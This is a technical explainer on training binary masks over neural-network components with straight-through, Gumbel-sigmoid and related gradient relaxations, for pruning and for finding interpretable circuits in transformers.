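# Continuous relaxations of binary masks for selecting neural network components

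## Why selecting components needs a continuous substitute for an on/off mask

A large neural network has thousands of components, many of which make little difference on any one task. Engineers want to delete these to get a smaller, faster model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithms a trained network runs, want to find a *circuit*, a subset of the components that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task with everything else disabled. Both groups often search by gradient descent, the procedure used to train the network, which lowers a loss by adjusting numbers in many small steps. But a component is either in the subset or out of it, so gradient descent can't move it from one to the other in small steps. The usual methods therefore replace each on/off choice with a continuous or random quantity during the search, then convert it back to a yes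 or no at the end.

### A gate on one attention head

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which carry information from some token positions to others. On an input x, a head produces an output a(x), and the layer adds up the outputs of all its heads. An attention head is an example of a *component*, a part that a researcher can switch off as a unit. Single neurons, single weights and the connections (edges) between parts can also be components.

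To make the head switchable, attach a *gate* z to it, with z = 1 for kept and z = 0 for removed. The later layers then receive

z·a(x) + (1 − z)·a′

where a′ is the ablation value, whatever stands in for the head's output once the head is gone. Swapping a(x) for a′ is *ablation*, and the *mask* is the full set of gates, one per component.

Zero ablation sets a′ to 0, mean ablation sets it to the head's average output over a dataset, and counterfactual ablation sets it to the head's output on a slightly altered prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. With zero ablation, the formula reduces to multiplying the head's output by z. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) used zero ablation to switch off the heads of a translation model one at a time. Removing a head changed translation quality significantly for only 8 of the 96 heads in the encoder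 (the half of the model that reads the source sentence), and in half of those cases quality improved.

A component's measured importance depends heavily on the choice of a′. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage: ablation deletes the head's information, and it can also insert misleading information that later layers use as if it were correct. To isolate the first kind, they trained a constant a′ that hurts the model as little as possible. They tested it on a task where GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, this constant raised the loss only 11.1% as much as zeros did, and 33.0% as much as the mean did. So most of the importance that zero ablation measures on this task is damage caused by inserting the zero. Circuit researchers tend to prefer counterfactual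 values because they stay closer to activations the model really produces, but they don't always work better. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried their search method on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. It did poorly with activations from altered inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

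### The search problem and its size

Given a choice of a′, the problem is to find the mask that minimises

loss + λ · (number of components kept)

For circuits, the loss is usually the KL divergence, which measures how much the ablated model's predicted probabilities differ from the full model's. The constant λ is the penalty for each component kept. At the best mask, removing any single kept component would therefore raise the loss by at least λ, and restoring any single removed component would lower it by at most λ.

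BERT, the text encoder that Michel and colleagues also pruned, has 12 layers of 12 heads. That makes 144 gates and 2¹⁴⁴ possible masks, about 2 × 10⁴³. Selecting edges instead of heads gives far more possible masks. In a common way of drawing GPT-2 small as a graph, each feed-forward block receives the output of every earlier part through a separate edge, and each head has three edges from every earlier part, one each for its queries, keys and values. Li and Janson count 32,491 edges in this graph, 28,512 of them between two heads. The number of possible subsets of these 32,491 edges has 9,781 digits.

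The size of the search space would not be a problem if every component contributed independently, because one could measure each contribution once and keep the large ones. But suppose two heads do the same job, so that the loss rises by 1 only if both are off. Removing either one alone leaves the loss unchanged, so a ranking based on single removals would discard both. Li and Janson note that the loss is not guaranteed to fall as a circuit grows, under any of the ablation methods they consider.

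One can search greedily instead. ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, visits the edges one by one and drops each whose removal raises the loss by less than a threshold. On a task about comparing years, it kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) objects that such a search misses interactions between edges and that its number of steps grows with the number of edges. CodeLlama-13B, a larger model studied in that paper, has 3.88 million edges. Gradients are appealing at that scale because one backward pass through the network gives a derivative for every gate at once, with all the other gates at their current settings.

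### Why the penalty should count gates and not add them up

An obvious way to use gradients is to let each gate take any value between 0 and 1 and train it directly. A gate strictly between 0 and 1 is a *partial ablation*, a mixture of the head's output and its replacement. Allowing these values complicates the choice of penalty. The L0 penalty counts the gates that differ from zero, whatever their size, while the L1 penalty sums their values. The two are equal on a strictly binary mask, as *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* (Savarese, Silva and Maire, 2019) points out, but they differ when gates are fractional.

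For example, suppose that ablating a head completely raises the loss by 1, that ablating it partially raises the loss by (1 − z)², and that the penalty weight λ is 0.8. Under L0, the loss increase plus the penalty is 0.8 if the head is kept fully on and 1 if it is removed, so the head should stay fully on. Under L1, the total is (1 − z)² + 0.8z, which is lowest at z = 0.6, where it equals 0.64. This is lower than the total for either keeping the head fully on or removing it, so the L1 penalty leaves the head partly on.

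Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) write in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* that an L1 penalty produces zeros by shrinking every value, whereas an L0 penalty does not shrink the values it keeps. Li and Janson expect gates under an L1 or L2 penalty to settle at whatever magnitude works best. L1 has a second problem if the network's weights are also being trained. With zero ablation, dividing a head's gate by ten and multiplying the weights applied to its output by ten cuts that gate's penalty to a tenth without changing the model's function. L1 is still used despite these problems. For example, *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), which transfers circuits from one model to another, penalises the average of soft gates between 0 and 1.

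L0 is the right penalty, but it has no slope, since moving a gate from 0.60 to 0.59 leaves the count unchanged. Making the gate binary by passing a trainable number through a threshold doesn't help, because the loss then becomes flat too. A threshold is a step function, and Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) observe in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* that the derivative of a step function is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is infinite.

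### Training probabilities instead of gates

Louizos and colleagues get a slope back by changing what the optimiser adjusts. Let each gate be a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability θ, independently of the others, and minimise

(expected loss) + λ · (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ)

Each θ is usually the sigmoid of an unconstrained number, called the *gate parameter* or logit, so that gradient steps can't push θ outside the range from 0 to 1.

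We can now differentiate the penalty without running the model. The expected number of kept components is the sum of the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to each θ is 1, and the penalty pushes every θ down with the same force λ.

The expected loss is smooth too. For the two interchangeable heads above it is (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂), the probability that both are off. It also has a property that the soft gates lacked. With the other probabilities fixed, the whole objective is a straight line in each θ, so some best solution always lies at a corner, where every θ is 0 or 1. With λ = 0.1, for instance, the best one can do with the two heads is to keep exactly one of them, for a total of 0.1. There is no reward for a compromise at 0.6. (Descent can still end up at a poor corner.)

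The slope is hard to compute. The expected loss is an average over all 2ⁿ masks, which is too many to evaluate exactly for a real model. Sampling a few masks gives a fair estimate of the expected loss, but ordinary backpropagation through those samples gives no gradient, because each sampled gate is 0 or 1 and a tiny change in θ almost never flips it. The true derivative for one gate is the average change in loss from switching that component on or off while the others stay as sampled. Measuring this separately takes at least one extra run of the model for every component.

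### Weights that can adapt and weights that can't

How much harm a fractional gate does depends on whether the rest of the network can respond to it.

In compression, the network's weights can usually adapt to the gates during training. Louizos and colleagues trained the weights and gates together. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, started from a trained English–Russian translation model, put a gate on each of its 48 encoder heads, and continued training the encoder along with the gates. Removing 38 heads lowered the model's BLEU score, the standard measure for machine translation, by only 0.15. They kept the decoder, the half that writes the translation, fixed so that it couldn't take over the work of the removed heads. The rest of the encoder still could, and compression gives no reason to prevent that. If a gate is at 0.6, for example, the weights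 after it can learn to scale the signal back up. However, *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) treats compression as a search over masks alone.

The weights must stay fixed when the goal is interpretation, because a circuit that relies on retrained weights describes a different model. Bhaskar and colleagues freeze the network and train only the gates, and *NeuroSurgeon* (2023), a software toolkit for finding subnetworks, does the same. In a frozen model, a gate of 0.6 sends 0.6·a(x) + 0.4·a′ to the later layers. With counterfactual ablation, this is a blend of what the head computes for two different prompts. The model never had such a state in training, and its weights cannot adjust to it. A low loss at 0.6 is therefore weak evidence about the loss at 0 or 1, and the final circuit has to use one or the other.

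Partial ablation also interferes with training the constant a′. Li and Janson train this constant alongside the gates, but update it only on samples where the gate is exactly 0, because at a fractional gate it drifts towards a value that works well in the mixture but not by itself. Rescaling can mislead human analysts too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) sometimes removed redundant parts of a circuit by hand and scaled up the remaining ones to compensate. They thought this was harmless in their case, but warned that it can hide superposition, the packing of several concepts into the same neurons.

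### Bias, variance and four ways out

Any workable method can only approximate the gradient of the expected loss. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) describes two kinds of error, bias and variance. *Bias* is the gap between an estimator's average and the true gradient, and *variance* is how widely individual estimates scatter around that average. Under suitable conditions, training with an unbiased estimator is guaranteed to converge. Low variance allows larger steps, which makes training faster.

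Bias and variance in an estimator cause different errors in component selection. Suppose that removing a certain head would raise the loss by 0.05 and that λ is 0.04, so the head should stay. If an estimator puts the increase at 0.03 on average, the head will be removed, and more training won't help. An estimator with the right average but a standard deviation of 1 needs about 10,000 independent samples to reduce its typical error to 0.01, the difference between the loss increase and λ. With fewer samples, whether the head stays depends largely on chance. The best-known unbiased estimator with roughly this weakness is REINFORCE, which weights each sampled mask's loss by how the mask's probability changes with θ. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, 2026) describes the field as a trade-off between bias, variance and computation,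 since more runs of the model can usually reduce variance.

Four substitutes for the binary gate, or *relaxations*, account for most of the work on masks, and each makes that trade differently.

- Straight-through thresholds run the model with hard 0/1 gates and use the slope of a smooth curve in the backward pass, as Gao and colleagues do and as *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) does for a vision model.
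- Gumbel-based sampling adds random noise to the gate parameter and passes the sum through a sigmoid, whose temperature sets how close to 0 or 1 the gates fall; *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies it to speech models.
- Hard concrete gates, which Louizos and colleagues designed for the L0 penalty, stretch such a noisy gate a little past both ends and clip it, so that it often equals exactly 0 or exactly 1.
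- Continuous sparsification, from Savarese and colleagues, drops the noise and uses a plain sigmoid that grows steeper during training until it acts as a step, so its gradients are exact, but for a softened problem that only gradually turns into the binary one.

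## Thresholded masks trained with straight-through gradients

A step function has no usable slope for training. The *straight-through estimator* gets around this by setting each gate with a hard step when the model runs, then computing gradients as if the step were a smooth curve.

### The algorithm

Every component gets a gate parameter m, which can be any real number. Training repeats four operations:

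1. Set each gate to z = 1 if m > 0, and to z = 0 otherwise.
2. Run the model with these gates and compute the loss L. Each component contributes either its own output a(x) or its ablation value a′, never a mixture.
3. Backpropagate to get ∂L/∂z for each gate, and multiply it by a substitute slope s(m) that stands in for the slope of the step.
4. Update the parameter: m ← m − η · s(m) · ∂L/∂z, where η is the learning rate.

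The usual choices for s(m) are 1, which treats the step as the identity function, and σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), the slope of the sigmoid σ. The sigmoid's slope is ¼ at the threshold and falls towards zero on both sides.

Backpropagation can compute ∂L/∂z even though z is always 0 or 1, because the layer's output is z·a(x) + (1 − z)·a′, which is differentiable in z. The derivative ∂L/∂z is the dot product of a(x) − a′ with the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. It is generally nonzero even when z = 0, so training can restore a removed component, provided the program still computes a(x) for it.

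In code the whole trick fits on one line:

z = 1[m > 0] + σ(m) − sg(σ(m))

Here 1[m > 0] is the hard step, and sg, the stop-gradient operation, returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. In the forward pass, the last two terms cancel and leave the hard gate. In the backward pass, only the middle term has a derivative, so the gate appears to have the slope of a sigmoid. Replacing σ(m) with m gives the identity version.

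The gradient of an L0 penalty is multiplied by the same substitute slope, s(m). Each kept gate adds λ to the objective, so the full gradient for one parameter is s(m) · (∂L/∂z + λ). Since s(m) is positive, it affects the size of the update but not its direction. The parameter rises if increasing the gate slightly would lower the loss L at a rate above λ, and falls otherwise.

### From Hinton's lecture to masks over frozen weights

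Bengio and colleagues credit the estimator to a 2012 online lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They call it "clearly a biased estimator", and say that it has the right sign for a single layer of gated neurons but may not when the gradient passes through more layers. In their experiment on recognising handwritten digits, a small network selected about 10% of 2,000 hidden units for each image. Each gate was randomly set to on or off, with probabilities given by a sigmoid.

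Straight-through training gave the lowest test error of the seven gating schemes compared, 1.39%, against 1.89% for an unbiased REINFORCE-type estimator. The difference is 50 images in a test set of 10,000 digits, which is weak evidence for a general ranking. Replacing the sigmoid's slope with 1 also gave better results. One likely reason is that a gate with a 10% chance of being on has a sigmoid slope of 0.09, which shrinks its gradient about elevenfold.

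The choice of slope may matter less with modern optimisers. In *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise*, Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024) studied quantisation, where training rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values and uses the same trick to get gradients through the rounding. They proved that, at small learning rates, training with almost any smooth positive slope follows nearly the same path as training with a slope of 1. Plain gradient descent needs an adjusted learning rate and starting weights for the paths to match, but Adam does not, because it rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. The loss depends only on which side of a threshold each parameter is on, and the slope changes only how quickly the parameter gets there. A binary gate is a quantiser with two levels, so the argument should also apply to masks.

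*Piggyback* (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018) was the first influential use of this method on a frozen network. It adapted one image classifier to several tasks by learning a separate binary mask over the weights for each task, without retraining the weights themselves. Each weight had a real-valued parameter that started at 0.01, with the threshold at 0.005, and the gradient passed through the threshold with a slope of 1. On four of five new datasets, a masked VGG-16 network had a slightly lower error than a separately fine-tuned copy. On a dataset of car models, the error was 11.87% with the mask, 12.49% with fine-tuning, and 54.66% when only the final layer was retrained. A mask takes one bit per weight, about 3% of the storage for a full copy.

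Two practical findings from that work also apply to circuit search. Random starting values that switched half the weights off did poorly, and the usual practice is now to start with everything on. The gradient for a mask entry is proportional to the weight it multiplies, so layers with large weights get large mask gradients. Adam evens out these differences, and Mallya and colleagues gained about 2 percentage points of accuracy by using it with the same starting value for every mask entry.

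### Why run the model with hard gates

Thresholded masks are attractive mainly because every forward pass runs a real binary subnetwork. *Switchable Activation Networks* (2026), a compression method, trains input-dependent gates using the sigmoid's slope as the gradient. Its stated reason for using binary gates is that the network must run with true on/off switches after training, and the same reason applies outside compression.

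The benefit is larger for circuit search in a frozen model, because hard gates rule out partial ablation. The loss at any training step is the loss of a circuit that one could keep if training stopped there, and the penalty is an exact count of that circuit's components, so only the gradient is approximate. Thresholding also adds no randomness, unlike a related method that samples hard gates with Gumbel noise and also uses straight-through gradients.

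### Pruning weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues used this estimator to search for circuits. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, down to about one nonzero weight in a thousand, hoping the resulting circuits would be small enough to read. They then wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that had a loss of 0.15 with every other component mean-ablated.

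Their components, which they call nodes, are very fine-grained. Gates sit in four kinds of place:

- after the normalisation step at the start of each attention or feed-forward block;
- after the query, key and value computations inside attention;
- after the activation function of each feed-forward neuron;
- at the end of each block, just before its output joins the residual stream, the running sum that carries information between layers.

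One mask applies to all prompts and token positions. Query and key channels have separate gates, so a matched pair counts as two nodes. In retrospect, the team thought the pair should have shared a gate.

The parameters start near 0.1 with random noise (standard deviation 0.01), which leaves every node on. Each training iteration uses 64 pairs of prompts. The algorithm passes the parameters through the hard step, runs the model, and adds λ times the number of kept nodes to the task's cross-entropy loss. The backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid with an adjustable temperature. AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, then updates the parameters with clipped gradients and a learning rate that falls linearly over training. After every update, the algorithm clamps each parameter to the range from −1 to 1 so that no gate drifts so far from the threshold that returning would take very long.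 At a temperature of 1, the sigmoid's slope stays between 0.20 and 0.25 over this range, so the algorithm is close to the identity version with a smaller learning rate.

The method is sensitive to its settings. Gao and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.003, a temperature of 1 and a λ of 0.0001, but retuned these and several other settings for every combination of model and task. They used CARBS, an automatic tuner that balances how well a setting performs against the compute it requires. Tuning took 32 rounds of 8 parallel runs, so each reported circuit required 256 complete pruning runs. The first rounds usually gave poor circuits, but the results were much better by the end.

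After training, a bisection search finds the number of nodes k that exactly meets the target loss. This number sometimes differs substantially from the one reached in training, so even with hard gates, the final circuit may not be the last one run during training. The pruned model's confidence is often badly off, so a second step corrects it by fitting a scale and a shift to the output logits (the scores from which the model computes its probabilities), using 16 steps of LBFGS, a standard optimiser. This gives the circuit an adjustment that the original model doesn't have, and the team remark that it is unclear whether the correction is principled in general.

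The baseline ranked nodes by attribution, a gradient-based estimate of how much each node affects the loss, and kept the top ones. The learned masks gave much smaller circuits at every target loss. The comparison is informative because the two methods use nearly the same quantity. With every gate on, ∂L/∂z is the gradient of the loss multiplied by a(x) − a′, which is the standard attribution score. Attribution-based pruning computes this score once, in the full model, while straight-through training recomputes it for the current circuit after every update. If two heads are interchangeable, a single ranking discards both, but with recomputation the second head's score rises as soon as the first is removed.

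The search still leaves some nodes that barely affect the loss, and the team removed these by hand before interpreting a circuit. They also tried pruning with hard concrete gates but could not beat the thresholded masks.

### 74,160 gates in a vision transformer

*Sparse but Not Simpler* applies the method to DeiT-III, a transformer that sorts images into 1,000 classes, and looks for a separate circuit for each of 100 classes. It puts gates at eight locations in each of the 12 blocks: the outputs of both normalisation layers, the queries, keys and values, the attention output, and the hidden units and output of the feed-forward network. Queries, keys and values have one gate per head, and the other locations have one gate per dimension. There are 6,180 gates per block and 74,160 in all.

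A circuit has to reproduce the full model's decision on whether an image belongs to the class. The parameters start near 0.5 and stay between −1 and 1. Training uses AdamW for 45 epochs (passes through the images). The learning rate starts at 0.01 and drops to a fifth of its value every 15 epochs. The backward pass uses the plain sigmoid slope, σ(m)(1 − σ(m)).

The penalty is λ times the sum of σ(m) over all gates, a smooth stand-in for the count. Its gradient has the same form as with Gao and colleagues' exact count, s(m) · (∂L/∂z + λ), because the derivative of σ(m) is the same σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) that multiplies ∂L/∂z. With λ at 0.00004, a node's parameter falls whenever its local effect on the loss is smaller than λ. After one automatic search on the unpruned model, the same λ and schedule are used for all models and classes. The procedure therefore takes far less compute per circuit than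 256 runs for each task, and differences in tuning don't affect the comparison between models.

The study trimmed the circuits so that those of different models reproduced their models' decisions about equally well. After trimming, an average circuit in the unpruned model holds 15.0% of the nodes, or about 11,000. To check that the choice of nodes matters, the study also shuffled each learned mask within its location, which keeps the number of nodes of each kind but picks them at random. Before trimming, the learned circuits agreed with their models on 89.4% to 90.2% of the evaluation images, and the random ones on at most 67.9%. Half of these images belong to the class in question, so a circuit that always answered "no" would agree with a reasonably accurate model on about half of them, not much less often than the random circuits did.

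### Gates that flip back and forth

Whether a gate ends up on or off should depend on the *marginal ablation gap*, the change in loss from switching its component fully on or off while the others stay as they are. Straight-through gradients replace this gap with the slope of the loss at the gate's current value, z. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) states that, for randomly sampled choices, the estimator is unbiased for a first-order approximation of the true gradient. The approximation is exact if the loss is linear in z, because the slope then equals the gap. If the loss is curved, the slopes at z = 0 and z = 1 can have opposite signs and so favor opposite settings of the gate.

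Suppose again that partially ablating a head raises the loss by (1 − z)², with λ at 0.8. Removing the head raises the loss by 1, which is more than λ, so the head should stay. But the curve is flat at z = 1, so while the head is on, only the penalty acts on m, and m falls until it crosses the threshold and the gate switches off. At z = 0 the curve is steep enough to outweigh the penalty, so m climbs until the gate switches on again. The parameter hovers around zero and the gate keeps flipping, because neither slope equals the full difference in loss between the two states.

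*Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* (Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues, 2022) analyses the same motion in quantised weights. In a regression problem with a single weight, the gradient is constant on each side of the rounding threshold and always pushes the weight back towards it. Lowering the learning rate made the swings smaller but no less frequent. Two alternative surrogate slopes, one built to follow the rounding function more closely, changed the size of the swings but did not stop them. This would be expected if the slope affects only how fast a parameter moves and not its direction.

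Nagel and colleagues also measured how the flipping affects training loss. In MobileNetV2, an image classifier, with weights rounded to 3 bits, a large fraction of the weights were right at a rounding threshold when training appeared to have converged. They randomly redrew the state of each oscillating weight, with probabilities proportional to the time it had spent in each of its two states. On average, the redrawn networks had about the same training loss as the trained network (1.355 against 1.357), so the states in which training had left these weights were no better than a random draw. Optimising the states directly reduced the loss to 1.307. Similarly, when a gate hovers at its threshold, whether its component enters the circuit can depend on the step at which training ends.

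Other work has found flipping in masks themselves. *DeepBinaryMask* (2016) learned a binary mask for a video camera that records compressed measurements, and some entries kept switching even at very small learning rates. For transformers trained with sparse weights, *S-STE* (2024) describes a *flip rate*, the share of mask entries that change from one step to the next, which can stay at 6% throughout training when it should fall to zero. Those masks are based on the sizes of weights that are still training, so some of the changes have other causes. In *Pruning Large Language Models with Semi-Structural Adaptive Sparse Training* (2024), varying the strength of a decay penalty while retraining GPT-2 let the mask change more at the start and made it steadier towards the end. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) constructs cases where the straight-through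 gradient points the wrong way, and proposes adding information from actual changes in the loss.

Both circuit studies reduce the learning rate as training goes on. According to Nagel and colleagues' analysis, this narrows each gate's swings around the threshold but doesn't move the gate to the better side.

### Different runs keep different components

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, two runs with the same settings produced masks that differed in about 3% of the node decisions, or about 2,200 of the 74,160 gates, because arithmetic on graphics processors is not exactly reproducible. Each circuit has only about 11,000 nodes, so about a tenth of each circuit's nodes are missing from the other. The gates that differ are probably those close to the threshold, where a rounding error is enough to change the decision.

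Redundant components are another source of variation. Take the two interchangeable heads again, where the loss rises by 1 only if both are off. While both are on, neither has any slope, so the penalty lowers both parameters. The one that started lower reaches zero first. Its removal gives the other head a slope of 1, and that head stays. The result is a correct circuit with one head, but the random noise in the starting values chose which. (With exactly equal starting values, both heads would drop out together and come back together, indefinitely.)

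The vision study also compared two extractions that used the same image order, and found a Jaccard similarity of 0.65, meaning that 65% of the nodes in at least one of the circuits were in both. The circuit sizes agreed, so *Sparse but Not Simpler* compares models by circuit size and avoids claims about individual nodes. But when all images of the class came before all the others in training, the unpruned model's circuits shrank from 15.6% of the nodes to 11.9%, and their agreement with the model fell from 89.1% to 87.4%.

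These differences would be harmless if all the circuits implemented the same computation. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, tested this by reimplementing Gao and colleagues' pruning for simple English sentences. In one task the model reads text such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and must continue with "him". The pruning data contained only name pairs of opposite gender, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different starting noise and data order, and 77 runs reached the target loss. On name pairs of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero. These circuits used the shortcut, which the full model can't have been relying on.

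Any search that rewards low task loss can find a subnetwork that does something the full model doesn't do. Much of this problem comes from the objective, not the gradient estimator. Drori got a loss below 0.05 with only about 30 nodes on a nonsense task, where the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The real pronoun task took about 10. *Sparse but Not Simpler* similarly reports that circuits trained on labels could learn to assign images of an unrelated class to the target class, with 92.9% accuracy on new images. Its circuits are therefore trained on the model's own decisions, which removes the reward for learning a rule the model doesn't use.

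Normalisation layers are another loophole. Removing components shrinks the activations, and these layers scale them back up, so a few remaining nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori fixed the scales at their values in the full model, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. These circuits handled same-gender pairs better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

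## Gumbel-based sampling of masks

With thresholded gates, each gradient comes from the one mask that the current gate parameters produce. Gumbel-based methods go back to coin-flip gates, which are on with probability θ, and draw a new mask at every training step. To get a usable gradient from the samples, they write each coin flip as a step function of the gate parameter and random noise, then replace the step with a smooth approximation.

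### Writing a coin flip as a formula

The *Gumbel-max trick* draws one option from a list with given probabilities. It adds an independent random number g to the logarithm of each option's probability and picks the option with the largest sum. Each g follows the Gumbel distribution and can be computed as g = −log(−log u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2022) uses visitors to a scientific poster to explain why this works. If eight students and two professors arrive per hour on average, independently and at random times, the first visitor is a student with probability 8/10. The wait for each group is −log u divided by the group's rate. The negative logarithm of that wait is log(rate) + g, so the group with the shortest wait has the largest sum. Each option therefore has the largest sum with probability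 proportional to its rate.

A gate has two options, on with probability θ and off with probability 1 − θ. It comes up on if

log θ + g₁ > log(1 − θ) + g₀

or, after rearranging, if

log α + (g₁ − g₀) > 0

where α = θ/(1 − θ) is the odds of being on. The gate parameter is log α, and θ = σ(log α).

The two Gumbel variables appear only as a difference, which has a logistic distribution. Each g is the negative logarithm of an exponential waiting time E with rate 1, so g₁ − g₀ = log(E₀/E₁). This is below x exactly when E₀/eˣ is shorter than E₁. Since E₀/eˣ is a waiting time with rate eˣ, this happens with probability eˣ/(eˣ + 1) = σ(x), which is the logistic distribution function. The difference can be sampled using one uniform number u between 0 and 1, since logit u = log(u/(1 − u)) is below x exactly when u is below σ(x).

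The gate is therefore on when logit u + log α > 0.

### Softening the step and differentiating through the noise

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced the hard choice with a smooth function that has a temperature τ. For a gate, this gives

s = σ((logit u + log α)/τ)

Another group found the same distribution independently and called it the concrete distribution, so the two-option case goes by both *Gumbel-sigmoid* and *binary concrete*.

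The randomness now enters only through u, whose distribution does not depend on α. Once u is fixed, s is an ordinary smooth function of the gate parameter, with slope s(1 − s)/τ. We can therefore move the derivative inside the average:

d/d(log α) E[L(s)] = E[∂L/∂s · s(1 − s)/τ]

This is the *reparameterisation trick*. Each training step estimates the right-hand side from one or a few draws of u. The trick fails for a hard gate because a step function has zero slope at almost every u, even though the average loss changes with α.

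A gate with log α = 1 should be on 73% of the time. The table compares two draws of u for this gate, each at two temperatures.

| u | logit u + log α | s at τ = 1 | slope at τ = 1 | s at τ = 0.1 | slope at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.595 | 0.644 | 0.23 | 0.997 | 0.026 |
| 0.27 | 0.005 | 0.501 | 0.25 | 0.513 | 2.5 |

With u = 0.40, lowering the temperature τ from 1 to 0.1 raises the gate from 0.644 to nearly 1 and cuts its slope to about a ninth. With u = 0.27, the noise almost cancels the gate parameter, so the gate stays near one half but its slope rises tenfold. The first case is much more common, since the share of draws that give a gate between 0.1 and 0.9 falls from 73% at τ = 1 to only 9% at τ = 0.1.

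At a low temperature, the samples are nearly binary, but the gradient is usually near zero and occasionally large. For this gate, the slope has a mean of about 0.20 and a standard deviation of about 0.54 at τ = 0.1, compared with 0.15 and 0.08 at τ = 1. A high temperature gives a steadier gradient, but the problem being optimized is less like the binary one. At τ = 1, the average gate is 0.66 instead of the binary gate's 0.73, and most forward passes run a partly ablated model.

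Jang and colleagues recommend starting with a high temperature τ and lowering it to a small value above zero. In one experiment they used τ = max(0.5, e^(−rt)), where t is the training step and r sets how fast τ falls. In another, a fixed τ = 1 was good enough.

### Soft samples and hard samples

The soft version runs the model with s itself. The hard version rounds s in the forward pass and keeps its slope in the backward pass:

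z = 1[s > 0.5] + s − sg(s)

Here sg is the same stop-gradient operation as in the thresholded gate.

The hard gate is on with exactly the intended probability, σ(log α), at any temperature. This is because s exceeds 0.5 when logit u + log α > 0, or equivalently when u > 1 − σ(log α), and u is uniform. In the example the cut-off is u = 0.269, so both draws in the table switch the gate on. The temperature then matters only in the backward pass, and one can keep it high for a steadier gradient while still running binary masks.

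The sum of σ(log α) over all gates is the expected number of components kept when samples are hard, which is the quantity that an L0 penalty is meant to penalize. With soft samples, the sum is only a proxy, because a binary concrete gate never equals exactly 0. Hard concrete gates fix this by stretching and clipping the binary concrete sample.

The main advantage of the hard version for circuit search in a frozen model is that each component is always either fully kept or fully ablated. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) use hard masks on individual weights because a continuous mask could rescale the weights arbitrarily and so change the function the network computes.

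Soft samples trained better than hard ones when Jang and colleagues compared them on a generative model of handwritten digits with 200 binary hidden variables. In both cases, they rounded the variables to 0 or 1 for testing. The soft version reached a loss of 105.0, the hard version 111.5, and the plain straight-through estimator 116.0. On a second task, predicting the lower half of a digit from the upper half, the gap was small (58.5 for soft, 59.3 for hard). The rest of the network was training too, so it could adapt to fractional values.

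### What random masks add to the search

With thresholded gates, neither of the two interchangeable heads in the earlier example had any gradient until the penalty had removed one of them. With sampled gates that start at θ = 0.9, each head is missing from a tenth of the masks, and in those masks the other head's gradient reflects its full importance. The average gradient therefore reflects the pair's importance while both heads are still likely to be on. Which head remains at the end is still random.

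Sampling also helps with the gate that flipped back and forth, whose partial ablation gives a loss of (1 − z)². The loss has a slope of −2 at z = 0 and 0 at z = 1, and switching the gate from off to on changes the loss by −1. At a low temperature, nearly all the gradient comes from draws close to the threshold, which fall on either side about equally often. The average gradient then uses the mean of the two slopes, which for this loss is exactly −1.

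Sampling all the gates together makes each gate's gradient noisy, because the gradient depends on which other gates are closed. If every edge in the 32,491-edge graph of GPT-2 small starts at θ = 0.9, the first mask cuts about 3,200 edges at once. Csordás and colleagues reduced this noise by drawing four to eight masks per batch and applying each to a different part of the batch.

The amount of exploration depends on the size of the noise relative to log α, not on τ, because dividing the sum of the noise and log α by τ never changes its sign and so never changes which gates are on. To explore more or less, one has to rescale the noise or, equivalently, divide log α by a second temperature before adding the noise. Huijben and colleagues connect this to a standard method in reinforcement learning, where a program tries many actions at first and gradually settles on the best.

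### Csordás and colleagues on functional modularity

Csordás and colleagues tested whether a network that needs the same operation twice uses the same weights both times. They trained a network, froze it, and learned a hard Gumbel mask over its individual weights for one part of the task. Every weight started with a keep probability of 0.9. The penalty was proportional to the sum of the gate parameters rather than the probabilities, so it pushed every gate parameter down equally. At the end, they kept the weights with a probability above 0.5. They report that almost all probabilities had settled near 0 or 1, so the exact threshold matters little.

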